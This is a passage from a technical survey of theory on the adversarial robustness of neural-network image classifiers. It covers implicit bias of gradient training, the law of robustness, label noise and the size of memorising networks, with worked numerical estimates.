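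Their proof relies on an earlier result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If gradient flow on the logistic loss fits every training label, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. In the limit, it satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ · s(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point,

where w contains all the network's weights and yᵢ is the label of xᵢ. Training therefore favours small weights. For a linear classifier, this also maximises the distance from the training points to the boundary. In a ReLU network, the two goals can conflict.

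Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d perpendicular training points, each of length √d, half of them in each class. A robust network gives each point its own hidden unit and sets the biases so that each unit is inactive near the other points. Changing its answer on a training point requires moving that point at least √d/2. A second network sets all the biases to zero and fits the same labels with smaller weights. Each training point then lies where the units for all the other points begin to respond. An attacker can move a point slightly towards all the points of the other class at once, and the small responses of their units add up.

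This attack on the second network succeeds just beyond a distance of √2, or about 1.4. For d = 784, the corresponding distance for the robust network is at least 14, and the training points are about 40 apart.

Theorem 4.1 applies to any m points of length √d that satisfy

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. If each class has at least a fixed share of the points, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions has a perturbation with a length of order √(d/m) that flips every training point. The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, subtracted from points in one class and added to points in the other. The network can have any width, and the labels can be arbitrary, including wrong ones.

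The result covers very small training sets. For d = 784, the condition allows 261 points if they are exactly perpendicular, but only about five if they are random. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger sets, with up to d^1.5 random points, or about 32,000 when d = 1,000. At least 92% of the training points were on or near the margin, with scores within 10% of the smallest one. A single perturbation much shorter than √d, added or subtracted according to the class, changed the predicted class of all these points. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference in tests with m = d.

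These experiments used purely random labels, so there was no correct labelling and no adversarial risk on new inputs to measure. They also continued training until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond the usual stopping point. How well the theorem applies to ordinary training depends partly on how quickly a network approaches the limit. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies convergence rates from the perspective of adversarial robustness.

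### New inputs from separate clusters

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. Their data form k Gaussian clusters, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Each cluster has a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. Each cluster also has one label, and no training labels are wrong.

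With at least k · (log d)² samples, a network that satisfies the same first-order conditions classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) flips nearly all of these answers. A different two-layer network classifies the data just as well but withstands perturbations of length √d/8. It has one hidden unit per cluster, and each unit responds only to inputs from its own cluster.

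The fragile networks respond to changes along all k cluster centres at once, like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. That classifier's score at each centre is +1 or −1, and its weight vector has length √(k/d), so an attacker needs to move an input only √(d/k) to reach the boundary.

Suppose there are 1,000 tight, perpendicular clusters in a million dimensions. The theorem then requires about 191,000 samples, and an attacker can defeat the linear classifier with a move of about 32. The centres are 1,414 apart, so the nearest-neighbour rule withstands moves of almost 700. (The theorem doesn't give the constant for the trained network's radius.)

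The nearest-neighbour rule is robust here because every training label is correct. Flipping even 1% of the labels inside each tight cluster would make it fragile, as on the sphere. The ReLU networks in this theorem are fragile even without label noise.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at image sizes. If the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and the clusters have a radius of about 1, the conditions allow at most two clusters in 784 dimensions and nine in 3,072. With balanced classes and k clusters in d dimensions, the formula for the attack radius is 2√(d/k), leaving out an unknown constant. This is smaller than the robust network's √d/8 only when k exceeds 256. The theorem also limits the size of the training set. For d = 784 and a failure probability of 5%, the maximum is about 4,900 samples, a tenth of the number in the image experiments.

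*Feature Averaging* (2024) tracks gradient descent on similar data and attributes the fragility to a tendency to average features. A robust classifier would need to keep the clusters apart, but training with only two class labels does little to encourage this. This might partly explain why the ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100's fine classes was harder to attack than the one trained on the broad classes.

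Whether gradient training on clustered data produces a fragile network also depends on the activation function. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version in a network trained on nearly uncorrelated clusters. The hidden units then tend to learn the direction of each cluster separately, and the trained network withstands attacks up to a constant radius.

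### Weights that training never changes

A trained network can keep some of its random starting weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a linear subspace, leaving ℓ of the d input directions unused. Only the network's first layer of weights is trained, and each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to these weights. Because the inputs have no component in the unused directions, the weights in those directions stay at their random starting values, regardless of the number of samples or their labels.

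These leftover weights give the network a slope perpendicular to the data. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with standard starting weights, this slope is with high probability between √(aℓ/(2d)) and twice that, where a is the share of hidden units active at the input. For MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, with half of the units active, these bounds are about 0.49 and 0.98.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a suitable perturbation exists, which the slope at one point does not guarantee because units can switch on or off as the input moves. If the unused directions are a constant share of all directions, and the relevant active units a constant share of all units, the perturbation's length is of order |s(x)|, the size of the network's score at x. The same direction, up to sign, works for every input in the subspace. For points at the margin, the score after ordinary training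 is only polylogarithmic in d, while the inputs can have length √d.

At image sizes, the proof covers only tiny networks. It requires

ℓ ≥ 32 · (width − 1) · log(width² · d),

which allows at most three hidden units when d = 784. The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and have the required sign, the bound on the perturbation exceeds 45 times the score, while the inputs have length 28.

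The bounds on the slope have no such restriction on width, so they can be used to estimate how much leftover weights could matter. A maximum-norm attack of size ρ has a Euclidean length of at most ρ√d, which is 5.6 for MNIST at ρ = 0.2 but only 0.22 for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.004. With a slope of at most about 1, and ignoring units that switch on or off, the attack could change the score by up to 5.5 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Leftover weights in a two-layer network of this kind could therefore make MNIST images vulnerable, but they would have little effect on CIFAR-10 images at the radius where DenseNet121 failed on 80% of them, although deeper networks can have much steeper slopes.

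Melamed and colleagues suggest two remedies, starting from smaller random weights and adding a penalty on squared weights. The penalty shrinks the leftover weights by the same factor at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, both common choices, it takes about 74,000 steps to bring the perpendicular slope below 1/√d in 784 dimensions, or about 190 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128.

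In experiments on three-layer networks, using MNIST projected onto 32 dimensions and artificial data from a sphere, smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data. Attacks within the data subspace were almost unaffected. This supports the dimpled-manifold account for part of the vulnerability, but it also shows that a network can have weaknesses within the data subspace that smaller starting weights do not fix.

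### Why would the risk rise with label noise?

The attack radii in the three theorems on gradient training do not depend on η:

| Theorem | Data | Training samples m | Order of the attack radius | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular points, any labels | At most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) | √(d/m) | Training points |
| Frei and colleagues | k nearly perpendicular clusters, correct labels | At least k(log d)² | √(d/k) | Nearly all new inputs |
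| Melamed and colleagues | Flat subspace with ℓ unused directions, any labels | Any number | √(d/ℓ) times the score | Inputs in the subspace |

These theorems could help explain why networks are vulnerable without injected noise, but they do not explain why adversarial error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rises so steeply as η increases. Frei and colleagues describe the behaviour of networks that fit label noise as a very difficult problem.

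The T-shaped regions make risk rise with η, but Theorem 7 assumes their width instead of deriving it from training. In the experiment with human labels, the network that fitted human errors on CIFAR-10 was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. If the network had put a wide top over every wrong label, human errors on unusual images should have exposed many ordinary images too. The explanation therefore works only if the tops are wide around random errors but narrow, or far from most images, around human ones.

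Directions of low but nonzero variance are another possible link. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 of the 3,072 principal directions in CIFAR-10 contain 95% of the variance, as do 153 of 784 in MNIST. The data still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so a network can learn weights along them. If it uses them to fit wrong labels, as the minimum-norm linear fit does, more label noise would make its output steeper in directions that hardly affect test error.

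Label noise could also make attacks easier without making the network steeper. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, the attack radius is proportional to the network's score at the input. Fitting a wrong label may lower the scores of correctly labelled images nearby, so that a smaller perturbation can change their classification even if the perpendicular slope stays the same. One could distinguish these effects by training networks at several noise rates and measuring both their slopes along low-variance directions and their scores on correctly classified test images.

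## Does limiting the size of the network close the gap?

An isolated-point interpolator must store the position of every wrong label, which a small enough network cannot do. Limiting network size might therefore exclude the robust models that make the guarantee require so many samples. Theorists have shown that a network with few parameters must be steep somewhere if it fits noisy labels. It is harder to show that attackers can exploit this steepness at most inputs.

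### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, by Bubeck and Sellke, gives a lower limit on a model's Lipschitz constant. The model belongs to a family with p parameters of moderate size, and its output must change smoothly as they change. The m training labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ². If the mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

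Lip(f) ≥ constant · ε · √(md/p).

To fit m labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, a model needs on the order of md parameters, about d times as many as it needs without that constraint.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. For some constant c and any function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that the function's value differs from its mean by at least t must be at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). Uniform inputs on a unit sphere satisfy this with c of order 1. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

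The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, half of them +1 and half −1:

1. Choose one function f before seeing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, f takes that distant value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants.
2. About m/2 training points have that value as their label, so f fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−md/L²).
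3. Nearby parameter values give nearly the same function, so a family with p parameters behaves like a set of about exp(p) functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − md/L²).

This chance is tiny unless L is at least about √(md/p). The law is also close to the best possible, because on the unit sphere a model can fit any labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 by placing a bump on each training point. This takes m(d + 1) parameters to record each point's coordinates and label.

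### What the law requires of image networks

For 50,000 training images, md depends heavily on which dimension one uses:

| Data | md with d = number of pixel values | md with Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9 × 10⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁶ |

The usual CIFAR-10 versions of DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19 have about 7, 11 and 20 million parameters. These counts are 8 to 22 times smaller than md if d is the number of pixel values, but several times larger than md if d is the intrinsic dimension, in which case the law doesn't require the networks to be unusually steep.

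Even with the pixel count, the requirement is mild. Flipping 10% of labels that are −1 or +1 creates noise of variance 0.36, so ε = 0.36 for a model that interpolates. With the constant set to 1 and inputs scaled to length 1, the formula requires DenseNet121 to have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.7. But fitting opposite labels on two inputs √2 apart, a typical distance on a unit sphere, requires a slope of 1.4 anyway. The constant in the formal theorem is 1/512, so with c = 1 the theorem proves a Lipschitz constant above 1 for these data only when the model has fewer than 80 parameters.

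Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an earlier experiment on adversarial training, in a discussion they call highly speculative. On MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% once networks had about 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. They guessed that MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, which puts md between 10⁶ and 10⁷. They used similar reasoning to estimate that robust networks for ImageNet need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but the robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

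### One steep spot does not make a model vulnerable

A model can have a large Lipschitz constant and low adversarial risk, because the constant depends only on where the model's score changes fastest, while the risk is the fraction of inputs that lie near errors. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions and all have the true label +1. A model scores every input 1 except in one region of radius 0.01, where the score falls linearly to −1 at the centre. Its Lipschitz constant is 200, but less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁷ of the inputs lie within ρ = 1/4 of an error.

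A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure robustness either. If the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, a model can use that coordinate as its score. The model's Lipschitz constant is then 1, yet a perturbation of size 0.1 can change its prediction on more than 99% of inputs, because nearly all scores are close to zero.

The average slope over all inputs would reflect the risk better, but Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can interpolate the training data with an exponentially small average squared slope. They call the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and error under attack a "fantastic open problem".

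*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. An exact fit with Lipschitz constant L has an adversarial squared loss of at most (Lρ)² on the training set, but at least σ² on new noisy labels, so the difference is at least σ² − (Lρ)². The σ² comes from noise in the test labels, which even the true function cannot predict, so a large difference does not show that an attacker can do any damage.

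### From steepness to distance from the boundary

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average Euclidean distance D from an input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. They consider a finite family of exp(p) classifiers, with p at least m, and isoperimetric inputs. For uniform label noise and a large enough m, their Corollary 6 implies that every interpolating classifier in the family has

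D < max { (3K/η) · √(cp/(md)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/η)) },

where K is an unspecified constant. (The corollary also needs mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the decision regions.)

A small D does imply high adversarial risk. By Markov's inequality, at most a share D/ρ of the inputs can be ρ or more from the boundary. The model either misclassifies each remaining input already or changes its answer within the attack radius, so

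R_ρ(f) ≥ 1 − D/ρ.

For example, D = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2 give a risk of at least 75%.

This does not yet explain the effect of label noise. When a single isoperimetric distribution generates the inputs, any classifier that gives each class a fixed share of them already has D of order 1/√d. This holds even for the true labelling, which has no label noise. The corollary could be more informative when each class forms a separate cluster, and von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends readily to mixtures.

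The family must also be small. With 32-bit weights the family is finite, but p is about 22 times the number of weights. For DenseNet121 this is about 1.5 × 10⁸, which equals md for CIFAR-10. At η = 0.1 the bound is then about 30K√c, which is useless for inputs of length 1 unless K is very small. A second version of the theorem covers infinite families but limits only the average score divided by the Lipschitz constant. That ratio can be small even when the boundary is far away.

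In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy. The average distance to the boundary increased with width, as their theory suggests. The experiments used the standard labels, so they don't show whether fitting wrong labels does less harm to a wider network.

### Average slopes in nearly linear networks

In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, Dohmatob (2021) also argues that a large Lipschitz constant is not very informative, and measures the root-mean-square slope over all inputs instead. The paper studies two-layer networks in two simplified settings: random-features models, in which training changes only the output weights, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime described earlier. The fitted functions are combinations of m kernel functions, one centred on each training point.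 This class includes minimum-norm and ridge fits but excludes the isolated-point interpolator.

If such a model's training error is well below the noise level, its root-mean-square slope has the following lower limits, ignoring logarithms:

| Model | Condition | Lower limit on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide, random features or NTK | d larger than m | order √m |
| Random features, k neurons | d and k grow in proportion | order √m |
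| NTK, k neurons | d and k grow in proportion | order √(m/k) |

The minimum-norm fit reaches these limits in suitable cases. For a linear model on inputs of length 1, the slope of order √m matches Hao and Zhang's formula.

Paleka and Sanyal describe Dohmatob's result as similar to what they expect for neural networks, but note that it assumes a positive best possible test error, whereas theirs is zero. Theirs is zero because they measure error against the true labels. Against noisy labels with 10% flips, the best possible squared error is 0.36, so uniform noise meets Dohmatob's condition. The larger obstacle to deriving an adversarial risk is that a high average slope can come from a few very steep regions, so one would also need to know how the slopes and scores vary between inputs.

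Whether more parameters make a trained model less steep depends on the training method. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) proves that random-features models are not robust at any size, with robustness measured by the slope at a test input. According to von Berg and colleagues, the same work shows that enough parameters do make regression robust in the NTK regime.

### How large must a robust memoriser be?

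Other work studies how many parameters a network needs for robust memorisation, which means giving each training point's assigned label to every point in a ball around it. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) expresses the radius of the balls as a fraction r of half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. At r = 1, two balls with different labels would touch.

A ReLU network can memorise m training points, without robustness, using about √m parameters, ignoring logarithms and the d parameters needed to read the input. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) cites a construction for evenly spaced inputs in which width times depth also grows like √m. Kim and colleagues prove that robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation when r is below 1/(5m√d), or about 10⁻⁷ for MNIST. For r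 above 1/(5√d), about 0.007 for MNIST, they give a construction with on the order of md²r⁴ parameters, compared with md² for an earlier one.

The lower bound shows why larger balls require a wider network. Its construction places one point with label 2 at the origin and d points with label 1 at distance 1 along the coordinate axes. If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, its output stays the same when the input moves in certain directions. If it has too few, two balls with different labels contain points that produce the same first-layer output. Avoiding this takes at least r²d neurons in that layer, and hence at least r²d² parameters.

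For MNIST dimensions, 50,000 samples and r = 0.5, the lower bound for the hardest data sets is about 150,000 parameters and the construction uses about 2 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The law of robustness gives 39 million, which lies between them.

These bounds do not show that a smaller network has high adversarial risk. A robust memoriser must give the wrong answer throughout a ball around each mislabelled point, but adversarial risk is easier to keep low when those regions are small. The isolated-point interpolator is not a robust memoriser, yet it can have almost no adversarial risk in high dimensions.

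### A conjecture about small networks

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture a direct link between network size and adversarial risk. Their Conjecture 1 concerns networks with one hidden layer of k neurons, under the same conditions as their general theorem. It proposes that all such networks that interpolate have an adversarial risk above some constant once

m ≥ poly(k, d)/η,

up to logarithmic factors, where poly(k, d) is an unspecified polynomial. The conjecture refers to "a distribution" on the unit cube, which must mean every distribution to be interesting. For inputs confined to a single maximum-norm ball of radius ρ/2, the general theorem already gives this result for networks of any size.

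A counting argument, new and unpublished, shows that the choice of polynomial is crucial. By a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension V (the most points it can label in every possible way) can produce at most (em/V)^V different labellings of m points when m is at least V. Uniform noise with η below 1/2 produces any particular labelling with probability at most (1 − η)ᵐ. The probability that some model in the class fits the noisy labels is therefore at most

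(em/V)^V · (1 − η)ᵐ.

At η = 0.1, this bound falls below 1 once m exceeds about 46V. With V = 1,000 and m = 50,000, it is below 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so interpolation is very improbable beyond about 50V samples. The bound falls below 1 at about 760V samples with 1% noise and about 5V with 40% noise.

Kim and colleagues cite a bound of order p² on the VC dimension of a ReLU network with p parameters. A network with k hidden neurons has about kd parameters. With a polynomial of order k²d², up to logarithms, the conjecture is therefore vacuously true for ReLU networks, because almost certainly no network of that size can interpolate that many samples. The conjecture is only informative for polynomials small enough that the network can still fit the noise.

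The polynomial cannot be too small either. Take 50,000 uniform inputs on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, all with true label −1, and flip 10% of the labels. A network can start from a constant score of −1 and use one ReLU neuron for each mislabelled point z, adding

20 · max(0, ⟨z, x⟩ − 0.9).

This raises the score to +1 at z and leaves the other training points unchanged, since no two training points are likely to be close enough for both to be affected. With about 5,000 neurons, the network fits every label. Its score is positive only where ⟨z, x⟩ exceeds 0.95 for some mislabelled z, so an attacker with ρ = 1/4 can exploit only inputs with ⟨z, x⟩ above 0.7, and the adversarial risk is below 10⁻¹¹². (A smaller sphere fits inside the unit cube, with the attack radius reduced in proportion.) The conjecture therefore needs more than about k/η samples.

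For k = 1,000, d = 784 and η = 0.1, a polynomial of k + d would put the threshold at about 18,000 samples, while a polynomial of kd would put it at 7.8 million, which is too high to explain experiments with 50,000 images.

The same counting argument applies to the covering theorem. On the full MNIST cube at ρ = 0.2, its threshold is about 10⁵⁵³ samples. Fitting that many labels with 10% noise would require a class with VC dimension above 10⁵⁵¹, and hence a ReLU network with on the order of 10²⁷⁵ parameters. Even the lowest threshold calculated earlier for CIFAR-10, about 10³⁵ samples, would require more than 10¹⁶ parameters, up to a constant factor. The theorem is correct at these sizes, but no practical network could interpolate the data as it requires.

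No one appears to have published a proof or refutation of Conjecture 1 in its non-vacuous range by late 2026. The closest result for the same kind of network is in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026). For inputs from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution, Shmalo proves that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with k neurons that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(m/k), up to one logarithmic factor. The proof removes the limit on the size of the weights that Bubeck and Sellke needed.

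Shmalo's proof avoids this limit by using the kinks in the network's output. Each ReLU neuron bends the output along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel out. A Lipschitz constant of L therefore limits how sharp the bends can be, however large the weights are. For k = 1,000 neurons and m = 50,000 samples, √(m/k) is about 7, or about 1.4 with the logarithm included, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes other conditions of Bubeck and Sellke's law, including the independence of the samples. Both papers bound only the steepest slope, so neither shows how many inputs an attacker can exploit.
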